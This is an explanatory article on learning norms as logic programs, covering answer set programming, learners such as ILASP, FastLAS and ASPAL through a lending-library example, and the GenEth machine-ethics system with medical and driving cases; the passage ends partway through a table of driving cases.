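# Learning obligations and prohibitions as logic programs

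## What does it mean to learn a norm as a logic program?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules. The user supplies examples and background knowledge, and the system searches for rules that, together with that knowledge, account for the examples. Researchers have applied ILP to norms, meaning rules about what people or machines must, may or must not do. Some have learned ethical principles from experts' verdicts, while others have repaired the rules of online institutions or looked for the rules behind court judgments.

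Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, point out that ILP can often learn from a handful of examples and sometimes from one. This is part of its appeal for learning norms, because labelled moral or legal cases are scarce. The learned rules are also readable, so a lawyer or a nurse can inspect them and object. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, add that ethical rules are defaults, which hold in the normal case but allow exceptions, and logic programming has a mechanism for expressing such rules.

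A small lending library will serve as the example from here on. Members borrow books and return them. Reference books stay in the building.

### Facts, rules and exceptions

Here is a first attempt at the library's lending policy.

```
member(ana).
book(emma).
book(atlas).
reference(atlas).

permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B).
```

The first four lines are facts. Each is an atom, which is a predicate such as `member` applied to one or more arguments. The last line is a rule. The part to the left of `:-` is its head, and the part to the right is its body. The head holds whenever everything in the body holds. Lower-case words such as `ana` and `atlas` are constants, which name particular things, while the capital letters `P` and `B` are variables, which can stand for anything. Here `permitted(P, B)` means "P may borrow B", so the rule means that any member may borrow any book.

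It follows that Ana may borrow *Emma*, and also that she may borrow the atlas, which is wrong. One more condition repairs the rule:

```
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), not reference(B).
```

Here `not` means negation as failure, so `not reference(B)` holds when nothing in the program implies that B is a reference book. Ana may now borrow *Emma* but not the atlas. If the librarian later adds the fact `reference(emma)`, Ana loses her permission to borrow *Emma*. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in programs without `not`.

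Legal rules often have the same form. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code, and its rule for snatch theft ends with a `not` condition. Taking an object by snatching it is snatch theft unless the violence reached the person, in which case the crime is robbery.

Negation as failure also determines how a rule treats missing information. If the cataloguer forgot to classify a book, the rule above treats it as lendable. A stricter library could use strong negation, written with a minus sign. As Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, `-reference(B)` holds only when the program contains positive grounds for it, so a rule with that condition would not make the unclassified book lendable. In English, both conditions would be written as "not a reference book".

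### Answer sets

Much of the work on learning norms uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver computes a program's answer sets. An answer set is a set of atoms in which every atom has support from the rules. In *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda give the standard test for whether a set of atoms M is an answer set. The test first replaces the variables in the rules with constants in every possible way. It then deletes each resulting rule that contains `not a` for some atom `a` in M, and removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. M is an answer set if it is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies the rules that remain.

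In the library example, suppose M consists of the four facts and `permitted(ana, emma)`. We delete the rule about Ana and the atlas because `reference(atlas)` is in M. We keep the rule about Ana and *Emma* but remove its `not` condition, and it yields `permitted(ana, emma)`. The smallest set that satisfies the facts and remaining rules is M, so M passes the test. If M also contained `permitted(ana, atlas)`, it would fail because no remaining rule supports that atom.

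This program has exactly one answer set, but a program can have several, or none. Suppose the library wants to describe what Ana might do, as opposed to what she may do:

```
0 { borrows(P, B) } 1 :- member(P), book(B).
```

This is a choice rule. For each member and each book, the loan may or may not take place. With one member and two books, there are four answer sets, each a possible course of events: Ana borrows nothing, *Emma*, the atlas, or both.

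### Writing the ban on lending reference books

The library can turn its ban into a constraint, which is a rule without a head:

```
:- borrows(P, B), reference(B).
```

The solver discards every answer set in which the body holds. Two of the four remain, one in which Ana borrows nothing and one in which she borrows *Emma*. This suits a self-service gate that will not open for a reference book, but not a librarian who has to deal with a breach. Once someone enters the fact that Ana took the atlas home, the program has no answer set, and therefore no record of the loan or of who is at fault.

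Gupta and colleagues write all norms as constraints. In their scheme an obligation to do `p` becomes `:- not p`, a prohibition becomes `:- not -p`, and a permission becomes `:- -p`. They stress that a constraint only checks and never draws a conclusion, so an obligation to pay a parking fine does not make it true that anyone paid. To cope with breaches they switch the constraint off under named conditions. In their longest example a man must return a borrowed car, and a rule cancels the constraint if the car is wrecked. The library's counterpart would be:

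```
:- borrows(P, B), not returned(P, B), not destroyed(B).
```

That works for excuses someone anticipated. If a member keeps the book without such an excuse, the program still has no answer set unless another rule covers that case.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, start from the observation that people can violate norms, unlike most other constraints. They therefore use weak constraints, which penalise an outcome instead of excluding it. If the library's ban were weak, all four courses of events would remain possible, but the two in which Ana takes the atlas would have a higher penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first, so levels can be used to rank conflicting duties. In one example, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child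 needs to go to hospital. With the promise at level 2 and the child at level 3, the only optimal answer set contains the obligation to help the child.

A different approach makes the norm itself an atom. The rule for `permitted(P, B)` did this already. Because `permitted` and `borrows` are separate predicates, one answer set can contain `borrows(ana, atlas)` and lack `permitted(ana, atlas)`, so the program can represent what Ana did alongside what she was allowed to do. Obligations work the same way:

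```
must_return(P, B) :- borrows(P, B).
must_pay(P, B) :- must_return(P, B), lost(P, B).
```

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when somebody has violated another obligation. Such duties have caused much trouble in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a cottage that must not have a fence, but whose fence, if it has one, must be white. Having a white fence entails having a fence, so the best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, derives a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. The library program derives no comparable duty from `must_pay`, because it has no rule for doing so. Hatschka and colleagues also warn against treating the fallback as an exception, which would be a mistake in the library program too. "Return the book unless you pay for it" would let any member keep a book by paying for it,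 whereas the two rules above keep the duty to return it in force after the loss.

The author still has to decide what a missing atom means. In the library program, a loan is forbidden if no rule permits it. If the author instead wrote rules for `forbidden(P, B)` and allowed everything else, a loan that no rule covers would be permitted. A learner that has seen only a few cases has no rule for most others, so this choice determines most of its results.

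Finally, a rule can produce the violation:

```
violation(P, B) :- borrows(P, B), not permitted(P, B).
suspended(P) :- violation(P, B).
```

The breach is now an atom, so further rules can attach consequences to it. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, build whole institutions for software agents this way. Permissions and obligations are properties of the current state. When an event occurs, the program works out which institutional events it brings about, adds a violation for every unpermitted action and unfulfilled obligation, and then computes the next state from all of these. Every atom includes a time, which is needed for deadlines.

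Their model also separates permission from power. Scanning a book at the desk counts as a loan only if the person has the power to borrow. No loan takes place if a stranger scans the atlas, but if Ana scans it, the loan is real and also a violation, because she has the power to borrow it but not permission. A constraint cannot express that distinction, since it removes both events.

### The learning task

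So far a person has written every rule. Suppose instead that the library has lost its policy, and the librarian remembers only that Ana was allowed to take *Emma* and was refused the atlas.

Dovier and colleagues define the learning task using three inputs. The background knowledge B is a program given to the learner. The hypothesis space S is the set of all rules the learner may propose. The examples E are divided into positive ones, which should come out true, and negative ones, which should not. The task is to find a hypothesis H drawn from S, usually the smallest possible, such that B and H together explain E.

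In the library, B contains the earlier facts and one more, `novel(emma)`. The positive example is `permitted(ana, emma)` and the negative example is `permitted(ana, atlas)`. Let S contain four rules:

```
h1: permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B).
h2: permitted(P, B) :- member(P), reference(B).
h3: permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), not reference(B).
h4: permitted(P, B) :- member(P), novel(B).
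```

Rule h1 permits both loans and so breaks the negative example. Rule h2 permits only the atlas, which gets both verdicts wrong. Rule h3, the lost policy, fits both verdicts, but so does h4. As written, h4 has one fewer condition, so a learner that prefers short rules would choose h4, under which the library lends only novels. A single verdict on a cookery book would correct this error.

For anything larger than a toy, people seldom want to list S by hand. They write mode declarations, which are templates for the heads and bodies of rules:

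```
#modeh(permitted(+person, +book)).
#modeb(1, reference(+book)).
#modeb(1, not reference(+book)).
```

The first line allows `permitted` in the head, and the other two allow `reference`, with or without `not`, in the body. In a body template, the plus sign marks a variable that the head or an earlier condition supplies. A minus sign would mark a variable that the condition introduces, and `#` would mark a constant. The number limits how often the template can appear in one rule.

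These templates strongly affect which norm is learned. If they omit `reference` and `novel`, no general rule in S can separate the two books, and the task has no solution. If the head template has `#book` in place of `+book`, the learner can propose `permitted(P, emma) :- member(P)`, which fits both verdicts but only lists one approved title. If no head template includes `violation`, the learner cannot produce a rule about violations, however much evidence it has. Corapi and colleagues leave the choice to the designer and note that many declarations cover more of the specification but slow the computation, while few may give only partial solutions. The number of candidate rules can vary enormously. For the Italian articles on beatings and personal injury, Dovier and colleagues listed 21 by hand in one experiment and generated 93,996 from mode declarations in another.

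### Holding in some answer sets or in all

It is clear what it means for an example to hold when B and H together have a single answer set, but if they have several, an example can hold in one and fail in another. Law, in *Non monotonic Logic-based Learning*, distinguishes brave entailment, where at least one answer set contains the atom, from cautious entailment, where every answer set does. Similarly, brave induction looks for a hypothesis with at least one answer set that fits all the examples, and cautious induction requires every answer set to fit them.

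To see what hangs on this, add one more candidate to S:

```
0 { permitted(P, B) } 1 :- member(P), book(B).
```

This rule leaves every permission open. One of its four answer sets permits *Emma* and not the atlas, so brave induction accepts the rule as an account of the librarian's verdicts, although it is a poor one. Cautious induction rejects the rule.

The cautious requirement can be too strong, though. Sakama and Inoue (2009), in *Brave induction*, imagine a class of thirty students, of whom twenty are European, seven Asian and three American. "Every student is European, Asian or American" seems a sensible generalisation, but it is also compatible with a class of thirty Europeans. The observations are false in that case, so a learner that requires them to be true in every case must reject the generalisation. They proposed brave induction for situations like this, where information is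 incomplete.

Under brave induction, a learner that prefers short hypotheses never returns a prohibition written as a constraint, as Law and colleagues show. A constraint only removes answer sets, so if a hypothesis containing one has an answer set that fits the examples, the same hypothesis without the constraint has that answer set too, and it is shorter. The learner may well find the same prohibition as a rule about `permitted` or `violation`.

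Their own framework, Learning from Answer Sets, combines the two requirements. An example now describes part of an answer set by naming atoms it must contain and atoms it must not. Each positive example must match at least one answer set, and no answer set may match a negative example. If the learner has the choice rule for loans as background, a day on which Ana borrows *Emma* as the positive example, and a day on which she borrows the atlas as the negative one, it can learn `:- borrows(P, B), reference(B)`. Without the positive example, it could equally learn `:- borrows(P, B)`, which forbids all loans.

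Corapi and colleagues require the expected outcome to hold in every answer set. For institutions, this is often equivalent to requiring it in at least one, because a complete record of events produces exactly one answer set.

### Where the labels come from

Someone has to decide which examples are positive. In Corapi and colleagues' approach, the designer does this by writing down a sequence of events and the result it ought to have. In machine ethics, experts have usually decided. Dyoub and colleagues describe three systems, MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth, that use ILP to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another. Dovier and colleagues took their labels from court judgments in two Italian legal databases. From a judgment about a slap, for instance, their system learned that slapping another person counts as damage. Other researchers start from records of what people actually did.

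B, S and E do not record whether the person who supplied a label had the authority to do so. If the librarian misremembered, the learner fits the mistake. Law and colleagues assume in most of their frameworks that every label is correct, but concede that real data are unlikely to be so clean. Learning from observed conduct adds another problem, because people break rules. If members regularly smuggle the atlas out and the system treats every loan as permitted, it will learn that members may borrow the atlas. The people who build the system have to provide any check on authority. In Italy, earlier judgments can guide a court but do not become part of the legal code, so Dovier and colleagues marked each learned rule to show the user when an outcome rests on past judgments and not on the articles alone.

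Muggleton founded the field in 1991 with the paper *Inductive logic programming*, which drew together earlier work such as Plotkin's on generalising logical clauses and Shapiro's on inducing Prolog programs. For years most systems learned only rules without `not`, which made exceptions awkward to express. Gelfond and Lifschitz had already defined answer sets in 1988, and the first learners to use them mostly relied on cautious induction until Sakama and Inoue set out the brave alternative. XHAIL (2009) and ASPAL (2011) were brave learners that could handle negation as failure. ILASP, the family of systems that Law and colleagues built for Learning from Answer Sets, followed in 2014, and Dovier and colleagues ran its fourth version on Italian criminal law. Work on the foundations continues in papers such as *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025). "Stable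 model" is another name for an answer set.

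## How does a program search for rules that fit the examples?

The library's lost policy had four candidate rules, few enough to check by hand. A hypothesis can be any set of candidate rules, so four rules give 16 hypotheses and twenty give more than a million. A learner therefore needs a way to search without testing every hypothesis.

Suppose the librarian now remembers a third verdict. Ana was allowed to take *Emma* and a cookery book, and was refused the atlas. The cookery book is neither a novel nor a reference book.

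### Covering

Many early ILP systems built a hypothesis one rule at a time, by a method known as covering. The search starts from a rule that is too general:

```
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B).
```

This permits the atlas, so the program adds a condition that excludes it. Suppose it adds `novel(B)`. The rule now excludes the atlas and still permits *Emma*, so the program keeps it and crosses *Emma* off the list. The cookery book is left over. The program returns to the general rule, adds `not reference(B)` this time, and stops because no positive example remains. The result is two rules:

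```
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), novel(B).
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), not reference(B).
```

The second rule alone would have been enough, since it also permits *Emma*, but covering does not recheck earlier rules. A program that always chose the condition that keeps the most positive examples would have picked `not reference(B)` first. On larger tasks, though, making the best choice at each step may not produce the shortest set of rules. GenEth uses this kind of search to learn ethical principles.

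Negation as failure causes a more serious problem. Covering assumes that once a rule covers an example, the example stays covered. Suppose the program must learn which of the library's books are restricted as well as which loans are permitted, and its first rule permits the loan of any book that is not restricted. To explain another verdict, it later adds a rule that restricts old books. If *Emma* is old, Ana is no longer permitted to borrow it, even though the program had already marked that example as covered. Law and colleagues give this as the reason XHAIL does not use the covering loop of its predecessor, HAIL.

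### Turning rules into assumptions

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet street and assumes that it rained. ASPAL turns learning into an abduction problem in which the assumptions are about which rules belong to the hypothesis. An ordinary answer set solver then searches for assumptions that explain the examples.

In the version that Law and colleagues describe, each candidate rule gets one extra condition, which works as a switch. For the library, the program consists of the background facts and the following:

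```
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), rule(1).
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), reference(B), rule(2).
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), book(B), not reference(B), rule(3).
permitted(P, B) :- member(P), novel(B), rule(4).
```

0 { rule(1), rule(2), rule(3), rule(4) } 4.

goal :- permitted(ana, emma), permitted(ana, cookbook),
        not permitted(ana, atlas).
:- not goal.
```

The choice rule lets the solver turn on any of the switches. The final constraint discards every answer set that contains a wrong verdict. Two answer sets remain, one with `rule(3)` on and one with both `rule(3)` and `rule(4)` on. An optimisation statement makes the solver minimise the total length of the rules in use, so it returns `rule(3)` alone, which translates back into the lost policy.

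A switch can also include a constant. In one of Law and colleagues' examples, the solver must find a rule that makes one bird a penguin but not another. It assumes `rule(2, fly)`, which stands for the rule that a bird is a penguin if it cannot fly.

Corapi and colleagues used a finer translation for norms, with a separate assumption for each part of a rule. In their notation, the solver could assemble the library's policy from three atoms:

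```
rule(1, 0, (perm, (), ()))
rule(1, 1, (nref, (), (2)))
rule(1, 2, last)
```

The first number identifies the rule and the second gives a position in it. The head is at position 0 and comes from a template labelled `perm`. The condition `not reference` is at position 1, and the `(2)` attaches it to the second variable in the head, the book. The last atom ends the rule. The empty brackets would hold constants or further links between variables. With this translation, the program does not have to list whole rules in advance.

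XHAIL also uses abduction, but in stages. It first assumes the smallest set of facts that would explain the examples, such as `permitted(ana, emma)` and `permitted(ana, cookbook)`. It then collects the conditions that hold in each case, replaces constants with variables, and drops the conditions it does not need. Because it starts from the smallest set of facts, XHAIL can miss a shorter rule that a larger set would have led to. ASPAL avoids this problem by comparing complete hypotheses.

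### Learning from failed hypotheses

*The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) contrasts systems such as ASPAL, which encode the whole task as one fixed program, with conflict-driven systems, which add constraints during the search. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) describes the loop used by the third and fourth versions of ILASP. The program finds the shortest hypothesis that meets all the conditions found so far, then looks for an example that this hypothesis gets wrong. From that example it derives a new condition, which the failed hypothesis breaks and every hypothesis that covers the example must meet. It then repeats the search with this condition added.

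Here is the loop on the library's four candidates, h1 to h4, in the same order as the four switches above. Conditions such as `member(P)` and `book(B)`, which only give the type of a variable, don't count toward a rule's length.

| Round | Proposed hypothesis | Verdict it gets wrong | New condition on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rules | *Emma* allowed | must contain h1, h3 or h4 |
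| 2 | h1 | atlas refused | must contain neither h1 nor h2 |
| 3 | h4 | cookery book allowed | must contain h1 or h3 |
| 4 | h3 | none | |

In round 3, h3 and h4 are equally short, so the solver could pick either. The table shows the case where it picks h4. A single condition can remove many hypotheses besides the one that failed. Of the 16 possible hypotheses, 14 remain after the first round, three after the second and two after the third.

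The step that proposes hypotheses uses only conditions on rule labels, not the background knowledge or the examples, so it can stay fast even when checking a single example is slow. The program also checks the whole hypothesis against the examples before it stops, so a later rule cannot undo an earlier success undetected, as it can in covering.

The conditions in the table are exact, meaning that a hypothesis gets the verdict right if and only if it meets the condition, but Law shows that a weaker condition is enough. In one of his examples, the program must conclude `heads` and not `tails`. Three of the six candidate rules have `heads` as their head, so any solution must contain at least one of those three. A hypothesis made up of the facts `heads` and `tails` meets that condition and still fails. ILASP3 always computes the exact condition, which can be very long. ILASP4 uses a shorter one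 that may let some bad hypotheses through, so it may have to return to the same example, but Law found that it was often much faster overall. Both versions can also apply a new condition to similar examples, which helps only when examples carry penalties.

### Building a smaller set of candidates

ILASP first lists every rule that the mode declarations allow. *FastLAS*, by Law, Russo and colleagues, presents a system that works from the examples instead and never builds the full hypothesis space.

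Suppose the library's templates allow four conditions, `reference(B)`, `novel(B)` and the negation of each. They can form 16 rule bodies, including contradictory ones. For each loan that was allowed, FastLAS first writes the longest rule that permits it (type conditions omitted):

```
permitted(P, B) :- novel(B), not reference(B).       % Emma
permitted(P, B) :- not novel(B), not reference(B).   % cookery book
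```

It does the same for the refused atlas:

```
permitted(P, B) :- reference(B), not novel(B).       % atlas
```

Deleting conditions from this last rule only makes it more general, so every resulting rule would also permit the atlas and cannot be in a solution.

The next step looks for what the long rules have in common. The first two share the condition `not reference(B)`, so FastLAS adds a rule with that condition alone. It then shortens every rule as far as the boundary allows. The cookery book's rule can lose `not novel(B)`, but it cannot lose `not reference(B)`, since the atlas is not a novel either. *Emma*'s rule can shrink to either of its conditions. At most two rules are left:

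```
permitted(P, B) :- not reference(B).
permitted(P, B) :- novel(B).
```

Finally, a solver looks for the cheapest set of these rules that covers all the examples, and returns the first rule.

Law and colleagues prove that the reduced set always contains a best solution if the task has any solution. They prove this by showing that, for any rule in a best solution, the reduced set contains a rule that has the same score, covers the same examples and stays within the boundary. The user can score rules by something other than length, provided that the score of a hypothesis is the sum of the scores of its rules, plus any penalties for unexplained examples.

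### Learning permissions from violations

In all the library tasks so far, the examples use `permitted`, the predicate that the learned rules define. This is called observational predicate learning, and it is the only kind the first version of FastLAS could do. In non-observational learning, the learned predicate affects the examples only through rules in the background knowledge.

Learning norms often requires the second kind, because nobody can observe a permission the way they can observe a loan. Records contain fines, complaints and refused requests, and a known rule connects these to what was permitted. In the library example, the rule is that every loan without permission is a violation.

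Suppose the librarian cannot remember the verdicts, but an incident book lists Ana's loan of the atlas as a violation and her loans of *Emma* and the cookery book as regular. The atlas loan can be a violation only if `permitted(ana, atlas)` is false, and the other two can be regular only if the corresponding permissions are true. Reasoning backwards through the rule recovers the three verdicts, and the task becomes observational.

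ASPAL and ILASP need no special step to learn rules about concepts that the examples don't directly mention, because they test each hypothesis together with the background knowledge. Corapi and colleagues give this ability as one reason ASPAL suits the design of institutions, where the use cases describe events and the rules concern permissions and powers. FastLAS needs an extra step because it builds its rules from what each example directly mentions.

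Working backwards does not always give a single answer. Law, Russo and colleagues, in *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP*, imagine an organisation that is replacing its old access rules with numbered security levels for files and clearance levels for people. The old logs show only who could open which file. They show, for instance, that Alice, the chief executive, could open a certain financial file. With three levels, there are four minimal explanations:

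- Alice has clearance 3.
- Alice has clearance 2, and the file does not have level 3.
- Alice has clearance 1, and the file has neither level 2 nor level 3.
- The file has no level at all.

Law and colleagues call these explanations possibilities. Their extension of FastLAS, called FastNonOPL, works out the possibilities for every example, then looks for the best hypothesis that satisfies at least one possibility for each example. In their example, one solution fits all twelve pairs of people and files. It gives chief executives clearance 3, managers 2 and analysts 1, and assigns trade secrets level 3, employment files 2 and financial files 1.

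### Valid moves on a grid

D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, applies the method to an agent that moves around a ten-by-ten grid. The background knowledge defines which cells are adjacent and contains this rule:

```
violation :- agent_at(C, T), not valid_move(C, T-1), time(T-1).
```

Here `valid_move(C, T)` means that at time T, a move to cell C is valid. The agent commits a violation if it is in a cell and the move there, one step earlier, was not valid. The task is to learn the rule for `valid_move` from two walks:

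| Walk | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10,1) | (10,2) | (10,1) | (9,1) | (8,1) | no violation |
| B | (10,1) | (10,2) | (8,1) | | | violation |

Neither label includes `valid_move`. All four moves in Walk A must be valid, because a single invalid one would have produced a violation. Walk B has two moves, the step to (10,2) and the jump to (8,1), and at least one must be invalid. Walk A begins with the same step to (10,2), at the same time and from the same cell, which suggests that the jump was invalid.

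The templates allow two kinds of condition, `agent_at` and `adjacent`. FastLAS returns this rule, again without its type conditions:

```
valid_move(V0, V1) :- agent_at(V2, V1), adjacent(V2, V0).
```

A move is valid if the agent is currently in a cell next to the move's destination. This rule explains both walks. FastLAS finds it only when the user selects the non-observational algorithm with `--nopl`. With `--opl`, which selects the original algorithm, FastLAS prints `UNSATISFIABLE`, because the examples contain `violation` and it may define only the predicate `valid_move`.

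The rule also makes it a violation for an agent to stand still for one step, because a cell is not adjacent to itself and the background rule treats every move as invalid unless some rule makes it valid. Neither walk tests this case. If the designer wanted to allow pauses, a third walk containing one would show the error.

The labels on the two walks also fit a looser rule, under which a move is valid if the agent is next to the destination at any time during the walk. That rule has the same number of conditions but needs a fourth variable, so a limit of three variables per rule would exclude it.

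### What soundness and completeness guarantee

A learner is sound if every hypothesis it returns fits the examples, and complete if it finds a solution whenever the hypothesis space contains one. Corapi and colleagues state that ASPAL has both properties, because every set of assumptions that explains the examples translates into a solution and every solution corresponds to such a set. They contrast it with an earlier algorithm by Sakama, which used a covering loop and was sound but not complete. Law proves that ILASP's loop always ends, either with a best solution or with a correct report that no solution exists. The proof assumes finitely many examples and a program that is finite once constants replace the variables, but it puts no limit on how long the search may take.

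All these guarantees hold only within the hypothesis space. If the user allowed only two variables per rule in the grid task, the space would contain no solution, because the head of `valid_move` uses two and the rule needs a third for the agent's current cell. A complete learner would correctly report failure, even though a simple rule exists just outside the space. When a task fails, D'Asaro recommends checking how many candidate rules FastLAS kept, because a count of zero means the fault is in the templates, not the examples.

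The guarantees also hold only for the tasks each system was built for. The proof for the `--opl` algorithm covers only observational tasks, so the algorithm's failure on the grid is not evidence that no rule exists.

A learned norm can be sound without being the one the designer intended. The rule that forbids standing still, for example, is a sound result for the two walks. Corapi and colleagues show that their method converges on the intended rules if the search space contains them and the designer supplies every possible use case, but they describe this as an ideal case.

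### Current versions

The manual page ILASP's *Installation* gives 4.4.0 as the latest version of that system. D'Asaro's tutorial, from July 2026, uses FastLAS 2.2.0. The two programs accept similar input but differ in what they can learn:

| What the user wants | ILASP 4.4.0 | FastLAS 2.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with exceptions | yes | yes |
| Recursive rules | yes | no, but the background may contain them |
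| Choice rules | yes | no |
| Constraints | yes | only as rules with a head such as `violated` |
| Weak constraints | yes | no |
| A custom measure of the best hypothesis | no | yes |

Learning prohibitions as constraints, or a ranking of conflicting duties as weak constraints, therefore requires ILASP. FastLAS is usually the better choice for learning a rule about `permitted` or `violation` from a large set of records. It can also take in records as they arrive. According to the project's web page, spike-imperial's *FastLAS*, it can extend its candidate rules with each new batch without redoing the earlier work, and still find a best solution for all the batches together.

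The programs also treat negation differently, which matters for exceptions. ILASP automatically adds the negated form of each condition the user declares, whereas FastLAS uses a negated condition only if the user declares it separately. If the librarian declares only `reference(B)`, ILASP can learn the library's policy but FastLAS cannot.

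## How does GenEth turn ethicists' verdicts into a principle?

GenEth is a program that learns when one action is ethically preferable to another. An ethicist describes pairs of actions with numbers and marks the better action in each pair. The program then uses ILP to find a rule that agrees with every verdict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built it after several earlier attempts to compute ethical decisions.

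The first attempt, Jeremy, involved no learning. It followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely this was, and the program recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that most ethicists reject this theory because it can justify killing one person to save five.

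The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, which are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When two of them conflict, Ross's only advice is to use intuition. The Andersons wanted to learn a procedure for resolving such conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

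### Four patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx, their first learning system, dealt with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (the fullest satisfaction).

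A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and 2 on autonomy. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores 2, 2 and −1. The ethicists' verdict is to accept, because the decision is fully autonomous. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's gives the duty differentials (−4, −4, 3), which measure how much more the better action satisfies each duty than the worse one does.

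MedEthEx learned from four such cases:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, out of a conviction that there is no cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
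| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Each case also yields a negative example, because if accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting. The program creates this example by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign, so the first patient's negative example is (4, 4, −3). Without negative examples, a rule that ranked every action above every other would fit the data.

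This is the rule that MedEthEx learned, without the conditions that are always true:

```
Action 1 is preferable to Action 2 if
   autonomy >= 3
or nonmaleficence >= -1 and beneficence >= -3 and autonomy >= -1
or nonmaleficence >= 1 and autonomy >= -2
or beneficence >= 3 and autonomy >= -2
```

The names stand for the duty differentials. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores 2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. The autonomy differential for trying again is therefore −3 if the decision is fully autonomous and −2 if it is not. The last two lines require at least −2, so they never justify trying again when the decision is fully autonomous. When it is not, the health worker should try again if accepting would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

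Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the rule gives a verdict for each. It recommends accepting the patient's decision in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous, and trying again in seven of the other nine. Anderson and colleagues see support here for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, because any harm justifies a second attempt, whereas a benefit must be large to justify one. But this asymmetry was already in the training verdicts, since the ethicists treated the virus patient and the cancer patient differently even though their cases differ only in harm.

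### Letting the ethicist add duties

The Andersons next applied the same three duties to medication reminders, in a system called EthEl. In one case, a patient declines a drug that would only make them a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, give the scores as (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying. The verdict was not to notify, so the differentials are (0, −2, 4).

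In both systems, the designers had fixed the duties in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, moved to learning the features and duties as well, through a dialogue with ethicists. GenEth put this into practice. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define its parts as follows:

- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. An integer gives the degree to which it is present or absent.
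- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. Its integer gives the degree to which the action satisfies or violates it.
- An action is a list of these integers, one for each duty.
- A case is the list of duty differentials between two actions.
- A principle is a rule that says when one action is preferable to another, using lower bounds on the differentials.

The general form of a principle is:

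```
p(a1, a2) if  (Δd1 >= v11 and ... and Δdm >= v1m)
          or  ...
          or  (Δd1 >= vn1 and ... and Δdm >= vnm)
```

Here Δd1 is the differential for the first duty between actions a1 and a2, and v11 is the lowest value the first line allows for it. Each bracketed line is a disjunct. Action a1 is preferable if it meets every bound in at least one disjunct.

The ethicist supplies the features, their degrees and the verdict, and GenEth infers the duties. If a feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise that feature. In the opposite case, it infers a duty to minimise the feature.

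### Six driving cases

Suppose a car can take control from its driver. Anderson and Anderson use five duties, which are to maximise prevention of collisions, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to people. The tuples below list them in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Differentials |
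|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
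| 4. A hay bale is ahead, a car is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. A person is ahead and the driver has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

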